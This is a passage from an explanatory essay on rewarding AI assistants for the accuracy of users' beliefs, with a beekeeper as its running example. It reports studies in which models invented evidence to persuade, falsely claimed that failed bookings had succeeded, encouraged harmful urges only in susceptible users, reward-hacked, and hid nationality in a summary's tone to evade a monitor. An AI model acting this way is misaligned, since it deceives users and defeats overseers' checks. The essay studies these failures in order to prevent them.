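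These people judged their own documents, which is reasonable because they know what they want to say. The beekeeper cannot judge her own session this way, since someone with a mistaken belief does not know it is mistaken. CollabLLM's reward scores the document, program or answer that the conversation produces, so it does not measure the user's beliefs either.

### Rewarding what a reader comes to believe

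An earlier paper had already made a reader's beliefs the target of training. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had a model write a paragraph about a topic. A reader then used the paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward was

log(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer).

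With natural logarithms, the reward is −0.22 if the reader assigns the correct answer a probability of 80%, −2.30 at 10% and −4.61 at 1%. Like the Brier score, this measure gives the best average result when the reader's probabilities match the true ones, but it penalises confident errors more heavily. A model that is unsure what killed the bees therefore earns a higher average reward by saying how unsure it is than by blaming pesticide outright.

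In the first stage of training, the model wrote several paragraphs about each topic, and another language model merged them into a summary. The confidence expressed in each claim depended on how many paragraphs contained it. Training on these summaries taught the model to express doubt. The second stage trained the model with the reward, using two small models in place of the reader. One picked out the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

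Band and colleagues compared the result with a version of the same model, Llama 2 7B, trained only to give correct answers. Human readers answered about 60% of trivia questions correctly with either version, but with the comparison version their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points. The new reward cut this gap to 12 points. When simulated readers answered biomedical questions, the gap fell from 62 points to 34, so the model was still badly overconfident on subjects far from its training.

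Band and colleagues say they would ideally reward a model for the decisions people make after reading its text. Because those decisions are hard to trace, their reward uses the reader's forecasts instead. It covers a single paragraph, and the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so an early error could not affect a reader's next question. The model also stated many of its doubts as percentages, which people are less likely to misread than phrases such as "fairly sure".

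### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers could also ask users how helpful a session was, but a rating at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen next. An assistant can raise that rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collect the rating later, in four steps:

1. A simulated customer asks an assistant about three products whose details only the assistant can see.
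2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the consequences, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. A simulated judge who knows the consequences compares two such interactions, and training favours the better one.

They also calculated how much each customer really benefited. The benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product does not meet the requirement. Otherwise it is

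(lowest price of a suitable product) / (price paid).

A customer who pays £500 when a suitable product costs £400 therefore scores 0.8.

In the shopping task, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons. When the ratings came right after the chat, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely said two televisions had 8K resolution. When the ratings came after the simulated consequences, both satisfaction and real benefit rose. The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two versions of Llama-3-8B.

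| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions until they learned what they had bought. The beekeeper might likewise rate the pesticide session highly in autumn and very poorly after another winter of losses.

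The model that simulates the consequences should not have access to the chat. Otherwise, a claim in the chat that pesticide had killed the bees might lead it to predict that moving the hives would save the next colonies. Liang and colleagues point out that developers can prevent this by leaving the chat out of the model's instructions. They also say that more complex chains of events may need a different kind of simulation. A colony's survival over a whole winter could be one such case.

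The participants chose their questions from a short menu and read replies written in advance, so the study did not test how an early reply affects a free conversation. RLHS makes the rating more accurate, but it also produces only one rating for a whole interaction, so the rating does not show which reply deserved the credit.

### Rewarding each gain in belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, give credit turn by turn. They trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they measured b_t, the probability that the model itself gave to the secret word. The reward for turn t was

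final result + 0.1 × max(log b_t − log b_(t−1), 0) − penalties.

The penalties were for repeated questions, badly formatted ones and long games. If a question raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 4%, its logarithm rises by 1.39 and the bonus is about 0.14.

| Model | Before the main training | Rewarded for the final result only | Rewarded for belief gains too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
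| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

The table gives the share of games that each model won with words that did not appear in its training. The belief bonus also helped on other tasks. In a murder mystery, the larger model trained with the bonus named the culprit on its first attempt 28.5 percentage points more often than the one rewarded only for results. But training collapsed when the bonus had a weight of 0.5 or more.

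This reward uses the model's own belief. Auzina and colleagues did not test extending it to the user's belief. Developers can read a model's probabilities directly, but they would have to ask the beekeeper, or a simulated one, for hers. In the game, the model's belief rises because of the answers it receives, but a user's belief can also rise just because the assistant sounds sure.

#### Why falls in belief must count

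The formula above ignores decreases in belief, which would be a mistake if the reward were based on a user's belief. Suppose a user's probability for the correct answer goes from 0.4 to 0.7, back to 0.4, and up to 0.7 again. If only increases count, the assistant earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, though the net gain is 0.3. It could earn more by weakening and restoring the belief again.

This reward would even favour making an early error and correcting it later. The beekeeper starts out 50% confident that mites are the cause. If the assistant names mites at once, her confidence rises to 90% and the assistant receives 0.40. If it blames pesticide first, her confidence in mites falls to 15%, and the assistant then receives 0.75 for a later correction that raises it to 90%.

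When falls count too, all the intermediate beliefs cancel out:

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (b_T − b_(T−1)) = b_T − b₀.

Both sessions then earn 0.40. The reply that blamed pesticide gets −0.35, and the correction gets +0.75.

Auzina and colleagues nevertheless got their best results by ignoring falls in belief. When they counted falls, large negative values sometimes outweighed the reward for the final result. Their method is also less open to this kind of exploitation, because each question gets credit only for the final result and the change in belief at its own turn, so a question that lowers the belief gains nothing from a later recovery.

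That rule works in Twenty Questions because the answer comes immediately. The beekeeper might take several turns, or several days, to report a mite count. The assistant's request for the count would earn nothing unless it also got credit for later gains, and then the reward would have to include later falls too. Developers could try plain probabilities instead of logarithms. A change in a probability always lies between −1 and 1, so a single fall could not overwhelm the rest of the reward so easily.

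### Asking a few informative questions

Two papers from late 2026 train models in behaviour that could prevent an early error. One of them, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), is about choosing what to ask. It defines the value of a question as

(expected benefit of the best choice after hearing the answer) − (expected benefit of the best choice now).

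Suppose the beekeeper thinks there is a 15% chance of mites, treatment costs £30 per colony, and each colony is worth £150. Without a mite count, she would not treat, because her expected loss of 0.15 × £150 = £22.50 per colony is less than the cost of treatment. With a reliable count, she would treat only if she had mites, at an expected cost of 0.15 × £30 = £4.50 per colony. Asking for the count is therefore worth £18 per colony, minus the effort of counting, but it would be worth nothing if the result could not change what she does.

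For the experiments, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of the removed details that it recovered.

Training simulated 32 conversations for each request and gave every question in a conversation the same credit. The method therefore relied on averages over many conversations and did not identify the best question in any one of them. This worked well in this task. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78.2% of the details, up from 27.7% before training. Without any questions, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better.

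The model was less good at deciding when to stop. When it could end the questioning itself, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. Training with simulated users who lost patience did not solve this problem or make the model better with impatient users.

In a preregistered test, 76 people completed 456 rounds with the original or the trained model. They looked at a photograph, described it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then tried to recreate the photograph from the model's description.

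| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better images after fewer questions, although they read and wrote more words. The gains in similarity were small, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Pranav M R and colleagues did not establish that people were more satisfied with the images. They also compared the trained model only with its original version.

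The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it. The beekeeper may not know whether her colonies had mites, so a good question would often prompt her to check.

### Waiting for enough evidence

In the other paper, Sin and colleagues train models not to answer too early. In one of its puzzles, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The model has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, so it must be under cup 2 or cup 4. A reward based on the final answer would give full credit to half of all guesses at this point.

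The new method uses a teaching program that works out which answers the evidence still allows and how likely each one is. The model's reward for an action is

log(probability that the teacher would choose this action).

Lifting another cup earns close to 0, while naming cup 4 earns about −7 whether or not the cylinder is there. The method also samples several actions at the same point in a puzzle and compares them, so a sensible early step does not lose credit because of a bad guess later.

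The researchers trained three models on simple games and tested them on new versions of the games and on two other sets of tasks. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test set, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training on the final result alone, with a similar learning method, lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average. The table shows the combined results for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

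| How the task ended | Before training | Trained on the final result | Trained to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with enough evidence | 11.0% | 9.3% | 36.1% |
| Right answer given too early | 11.5% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Wrong answer given too early | 74.8% | 77.1% | 32.4% |
| Wrong answer despite enough evidence | 1.7% | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| No answer | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The improvement came from collecting more evidence before answering. With the same amount of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than the original ones. The trained models were also less likely to answer while uncertain. Before each action, a model listed the answers it had not ruled out. When the evidence was insufficient and the list had several answers, the original models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%.

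Rewarding only the accuracy of these lists did not have this effect. In a test with Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy stayed the same on the games and fell on the other tasks. So an assistant that has learned to state its doubts accurately, like Band and colleagues' model, may still need to learn when to hold back an answer.

The method requires a program that can calculate exactly what the evidence implies, which is possible in a puzzle but not for most real questions. There was also no user who might lose patience. Failing to answer 9.4% of the time may be acceptable in a game, but a beekeeper who gets no diagnosis may ask elsewhere.

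### Rewarding what a student can do later

A tutor should leave students able to solve problems without it. If developers reward a tutor for correct answers during the lesson, it can earn the most by giving the answers away. A better reward would be

(score on new problems without the tutor after the lessons) − (score on similar problems before them).

The fact-checking assistant Althea would have received a high reward for success in the session but little or none for users' later ability, because its benefit did not carry over to new claims.

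None of the training methods described here used a later test of this kind, and such a test would be hard to simulate. The simulated student in Teo and colleagues' study did not learn from its own earlier attempts, and a tutor trained with a student like that would learn little about what helps people. Real students would provide better information, but slowly. Developers would also have to account for students who never return for the test, because otherwise the tutor could earn a high score by driving away weaker students.

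### A possible design for the beekeeper's assistant

The following design is an illustration, put together from methods that researchers have mostly tested separately:

1. Developers and bee experts write a large set of cases. Each has a hidden cause and a record of what the beekeeper would find if she counted mites or had dead bees tested. Cases that begin with the same message have different causes, in realistic proportions.
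2. A simulated beekeeper starts each case with her own beliefs and limited patience. Developers first check that she responds to early errors as people do.
3. At each turn, the assistant writes several possible replies. The simulation continues the session from each of them several times.
4. When a session ends, a copy of the simulated beekeeper states how likely she thinks each cause is and what she will do. A separate program works out the consequences from the case record, without reading the conversation.
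5. The reward is the improvement in her Brier score plus the value of her decisions, minus a small charge for each turn. Training favours replies that score above the average of the alternatives at the same point.
6. Developers test the assistant with real beekeepers on new cases, and later ask them to diagnose another case without it.

| Part of the design | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
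| Cases with a hidden answer | Word games, image requests and visual puzzles |
| Scoring a reply by simulating what follows | CollabLLM, on documents, code and maths |
| Rewarding a reader's probabilities | Band and colleagues, for single paragraphs |
| Simulating consequences before scoring | RLHS, for shopping, restaurants and choosing courses |
| Comparing several actions at the same point | Sin and colleagues, without users |
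| Rewarding a user's beliefs after a whole session | Not tested in these studies |
| Rewarding or measuring later ability without the assistant | Not tested in these studies |

The mixture of causes in the first step is essential. Suppose mites are to blame in 60% of the cases that begin with the beekeeper's message, and she starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that they are. The assistant could confidently name mites, which would leave her 90% sure. It could say mites are 60% likely to be the cause, and she would believe that. Or it could ask for a mite count. Suppose 80% of beekeepers provide one, and they end up believing there is a 90% chance that mites are to blame if they are, and a 10% chance if they are not. The other 20% leave with their original belief.

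| First reply | Average Brier score if mites are to blame in 60% of cases | Average Brier score if mites are always to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently names mites | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Says mites are 60% likely | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Asks for a mite count | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Lower scores are better, and asking for a count gets the better score when the causes vary. If mites were the cause in every training case, the assistant would learn to name them without asking.

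The result also depends on how willing the simulated beekeepers are to count mites. With a penalty of 0.02 for the additional turns, asking for a count scores higher than giving the 60% estimate only if more than about 22% of beekeepers provide it. If nearly all simulated beekeepers counted mites when few real ones would, training would reward the assistant for asking a question that most people never answer.

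## Objections to rewarding an assistant for what users come to believe

The design at the end of the previous section rewards an assistant when the beekeeper's beliefs become more accurate. It does not check how the assistant changed them, and it assumes that developers know the right answer and that she wants her inquiry guided. Critics can object to each of these points, and grading single answers would avoid some of these problems.

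### Manipulation towards the truth

Suppose mites killed a beekeeper's colonies, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that they did. The assistant could help her count mites, or it could falsely claim that inspectors had found mites in every apiary near hers. If either reply would raise her estimate to 90%, both earn the same reward. Scoring her belief against the truth discourages the assistant from arguing for the wrong cause, but it can still reward the assistant for making up evidence for the right one.

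Researchers already use nearly the same reward to train models in persuasion. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to win arguments in invented situations. In one, it had to get a senior doctor to give up a protocol he had helped to develop. Another model played the doctor. After each reply, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of this listener, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal. They averaged the probability of "yes" minus that of "no" to get a belief score, B_t, and rewarded each turn by

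(B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2.

If the questions were about whether mites had killed the bees, this reward would be for informing the beekeeper. Liu and colleagues added a larger reward for the listener's final decision, and no part of the reward depended on whether the proposal was right. Their model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test conversations, compared with 35.8% for a model trained without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best model given only instructions. Auzina and colleagues also reward changes in belief, but in the model's own beliefs.

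The trained model's methods look fairly harmless. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question about the listener's concerns, and it later moved on to concrete plans. But the reward contained no penalty for pressure or manipulation, and all the listeners were models.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) counted dishonest tactics. They trained models to play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and persuade a model juror to convict. The reward was essentially the rise in the juror's probability of conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a model invented more. With a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average gain to 0.86 for both main models, from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Invented claims rose from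 about one per case to more than six.

Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger gains, but the reward did not favour them over invented claims. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims when the researchers asked about them, so not all of these claims were invented deliberately.

An assistant rewarded for accurate beliefs has to work out which side to take, unlike a prosecutor, who always argues for conviction. The reward also limits how far the assistant should push. If the evidence makes mites 70% likely, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 when the beekeeper ends at 70% and 0.29 when she ends at 99%. But because the score depends only on her final belief, it can still reward exaggeration. A sceptical beekeeper who hears "70%" might move only to 60%, for an expected score of 0.22, and the assistant would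 then do better by exaggerating until she reached 70%.

It is less clear whether dishonesty works better on real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that telling a model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but did not significantly increase persuasion. A ban on false claims might therefore make an assistant only slightly less persuasive. A ban on flattery might have a larger effect, because in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, flattery was the tactic most associated with success. Advisers in those experiments had an advantage when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident, so people's own judgement would not reliably ensure that honest argument earned more reward.

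### Users who are easier to influence

A model may also learn to manipulate only the people who are susceptible to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as drug use. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others proper advice.

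Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model that targeted the 2% of users who were susceptible. Reading transcripts could miss it too, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including no susceptible users.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour hardly helped in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

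These users rewarded what pleased them, so the experiment does not directly test rewarding accurate beliefs. A reward like the one in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), discussed below, would not solve this problem either, because an assistant can flatter someone in a single reply. Having users rate the assistant after they learn the facts, as in RLHS, would penalise the false booking. It might not penalise an assistant that told only its most deferential users that every expert blames mites, if mites really were to blame.

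### Plans that overseers cannot follow

When training rewards the result of a whole session, an early reply gets credit for what it makes possible later. An assistant could learn from this to ask for a mite count. It could also learn to open with several facts that the beekeeper can easily check, then use the trust it has gained to make a claim without evidence, and neither reply would look suspicious by itself.

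Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*: a strategy that earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want, and that needs at least two steps to work. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the incentive for it by changing what each step is trained to maximise:

ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval.

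The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step will help later, made without seeing its results. A bee expert could approve a request for a mite count because a count distinguishes between possible causes. The assistant would still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the expert could recognize as useful.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model since replaced, had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When trained with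 MONA instead, the model made somewhat less accurate decisions but did not use nationality.

The hidden signals returned when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and based the approval on those simulated results. This is a problem for the design in the previous section, which continues a simulated session from each possible reply and rewards the replies that lead to good endings. Developers who used MONA would have to give up that step.

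Expert ratings of individual replies can miss what the outcome of an inquiry would show. An expert might not see the value of an unusual question that helps beekeepers find the cause of a problem, or might approve replies that don't help. In the UK medical trial, the chatbots usually named a relevant condition, and a doctor might well have approved of that. But most users left the condition out of their answers, which reviewing the chatbots' replies alone would not have revealed.

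Approval is also hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid game in which a program can cheat by blocking a camera to score twice. In the published results, the program cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. With ideal approval, it never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it, the best version did not cheat either, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot with little training, so better versions may be possible.

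Evidence that assistants learn such plans in conversation is still limited. Farquhar and colleagues' language experiments had only two steps and no user. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for future systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate, not for the models of early 2025.

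### Who decides what is true

To reward accurate beliefs, developers need an answer key. Errors in the key harm any kind of training, but with this reward the assistant also learns to persuade users of those errors. For example, if a beekeeper correctly believes that a colony starved but the key lists mites as the cause, training rewards the assistant for changing the beekeeper's mind.

Random mistakes in the answer key do limited damage. Suppose there are two possible causes, the key is wrong in 10% of cases, and the evidence makes mites 95% likely. The assistant then earns the most by making the user 86% confident that mites are the cause (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), which is somewhat too cautious. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the experts who wrote the key blamed mites whenever they found any, the assistant would learn to do the same and pass the habit on to every user.

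AI companies have been wary of asking models to change people's minds. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. A later version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, has the principle "Seek the truth together", which includes not steering users with an agenda. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to state well-calibrated uncertainty even where this conflicts with official scientific bodies. It also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

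Developers can reduce the problem by training on cases that someone has settled independently, for example with laboratory tests, and by using probabilities where experts disagree. These methods leave out many political and moral questions. DeliberationBench offers a comparison for some of these questions, but Hewitt and colleagues do not propose it as a training target.

Training cases should also include users who know something the assistant does not. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should give an AI system's judgement significant weight but combine it with their own reasons rather than let it replace them. If a simulated beekeeper has seen that her hives ran out of food, an assistant that overrides her would lose reward, and one that asks what she saw would gain it. This works only if the answer key used for scoring is right about her case.

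### Users who only want an answer

When the beekeeper asks how far to move her hives from the fields, she may want only a distance. An assistant rewarded for what she ends up believing about the cause has a reason to question her first. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes this conflict between satisfying users and improving their thinking. Users may find additional perspectives irrelevant or pedantic, and the paper leaves open how much friction is right and when an assistant is justified in imposing it.

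*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open but favour what the designer thinks best. It proposes that assistants ask questions that help people inquire for themselves. But questions can steer people too. If an assistant asks a beekeeper only about mites, it directs the beekeeper's attention much as a claim about mites would.

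A better reply would give her the distance and add one sentence saying that mites are a common cause of winter losses and that she could check for them before moving anything. She would get what she asked for and could ignore the rest. The objection is stronger when the assistant withholds the answer or brings up mites again after she has declined the suggestion.

Even a user who ends up with the right belief may have gained little. *Position* (2026) argues that a constant supply of explanations can give users an illusion of understanding while they lose the ability to check answers whose sources are hidden. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim.

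Two beekeepers might both be 90% sure that mites are harming their bees, one because the assistant said so and the other because she counted the mites. Scoring their final beliefs would give both the same result. But if a confident neighbour then blamed pesticide, the first would be more likely to change her mind, because she has no evidence of her own to set against the claim. Developers could add such a challenge after a simulated session. They could also reward what users can later do alone, since the Althea trial showed that success in a session may not carry over.

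Users don't need to reason their way to every belief. Someone who looks up the dose of a mite treatment can reasonably rely on a trustworthy source, as people do with a pharmacist. Making them work out the dose themselves would waste their time and might be dangerous.

### The case for grading single answers

Developers could avoid most of these difficulties by continuing to grade one reply at a time. They can check a reply against a source without simulating a user, and reuse the same question for every new model. If the reply is wrong, they know where the error is, but when a whole session ends badly, the cause could be any of the assistant's replies, something the user didn't mention, or a correct reply the user ignored.

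More accurate first answers would also prevent many bad sessions. Suppose 20% of first replies are wrong, and a wrong reply raises the user's chance of ending the session mistaken by 10 percentage points. Wrong replies then add 2 mistaken users per 100 sessions. Reducing the error rate to 5% would lower this to 0.5, without any session-level training. Even if users came to trust the more accurate assistant so much that a wrong reply was twice as likely to mislead them, wrong replies would add 1 mistaken user per 100 sessions, half the original number.

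Accuracy helps less when the first message lacks the necessary information. No model can reliably diagnose the beekeeper's colonies just from knowing that they died, so the right first reply may be a question. Accuracy also does not help when users do not adopt a correct answer, as in the UK medical trial.

A grader who knows the true cause and scores each reply separately can catch some of these failures, for example by marking down the reply about beeswax for leaving her assumption unchallenged. Sin and colleagues similarly scored single actions by whether the evidence so far justified an answer. Such grading takes more work than checking facts, but it still shows which reply was at fault.

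### Comparing the compromises

Three compromises would keep some of the benefits of session scores while reducing the risks.

| Compromise | What it helps with most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure whole sessions but train on single turns | Plans that overseers cannot follow | Graders approve replies that do not help users |
| Reward good practice instead of belief | Disputed answers and users' independence | Assistants learn the right phrases without the substance |
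| Limit the permitted means of influence | Manipulation | Assistants learn tactics that the checks miss |

Under the first approach, developers use sessions with real people to find out which replies help, then revise the instructions they give to graders. If trials showed that users overlook a diagnosis in a long list, graders could favour shorter lists. The assistant never receives a reward for changing anyone's belief. Some pressure to exploit the score remains, because developers will keep the versions that score well on sessions, but choosing among a few versions gives a model far less opportunity to do so than thousands of training steps do.

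Rewarding good practice requires a way to recognise it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, labels replies in which the assistant admits uncertainty, encourages users to test their beliefs against reality, or leaves a decision to them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants correct mistakes without being asked. A simulated user sends a paragraph with one false claim and no request, and a model given the false claim checks whether the reply corrects it.

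Developers can reward these features without deciding what the user should finally believe, although they still need to know which claims are false to reward corrections. But the features are easy to imitate. An assistant that added "I can't be certain" to every reply would get full marks for admitting uncertainty, and the beekeeper wouldn't learn which replies to doubt. Graders would have to check that the assistant expresses doubt mainly where it is often wrong.

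Anthropic's document sets specific limits on how an assistant may influence beliefs. It permits evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses and creating false impressions through selective emphasis. The last rule would cover an assistant that gave the beekeeper a misleading selection of true facts about pesticide.

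Wei and colleagues tested several ways to enforce such limits. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped a little at first, but the effect wore off during training. Models taught to spot invented evidence became almost perfect at it but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic worked better, cutting their use by 55% to 72%, with the largest reduction in models that had first learned from clean examples. The penalty also left the models less persuasive than they became without it. Misleading claims were harder to eliminate than coercion.

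An assistant can learn to evade the checks used in its training. The loan model got past its monitor by hiding nationality in its tone, and the booking assistant switched to subtler steering once its lies were filtered out. Developers could therefore reserve some checks for testing, so that the assistant can't learn to evade them.
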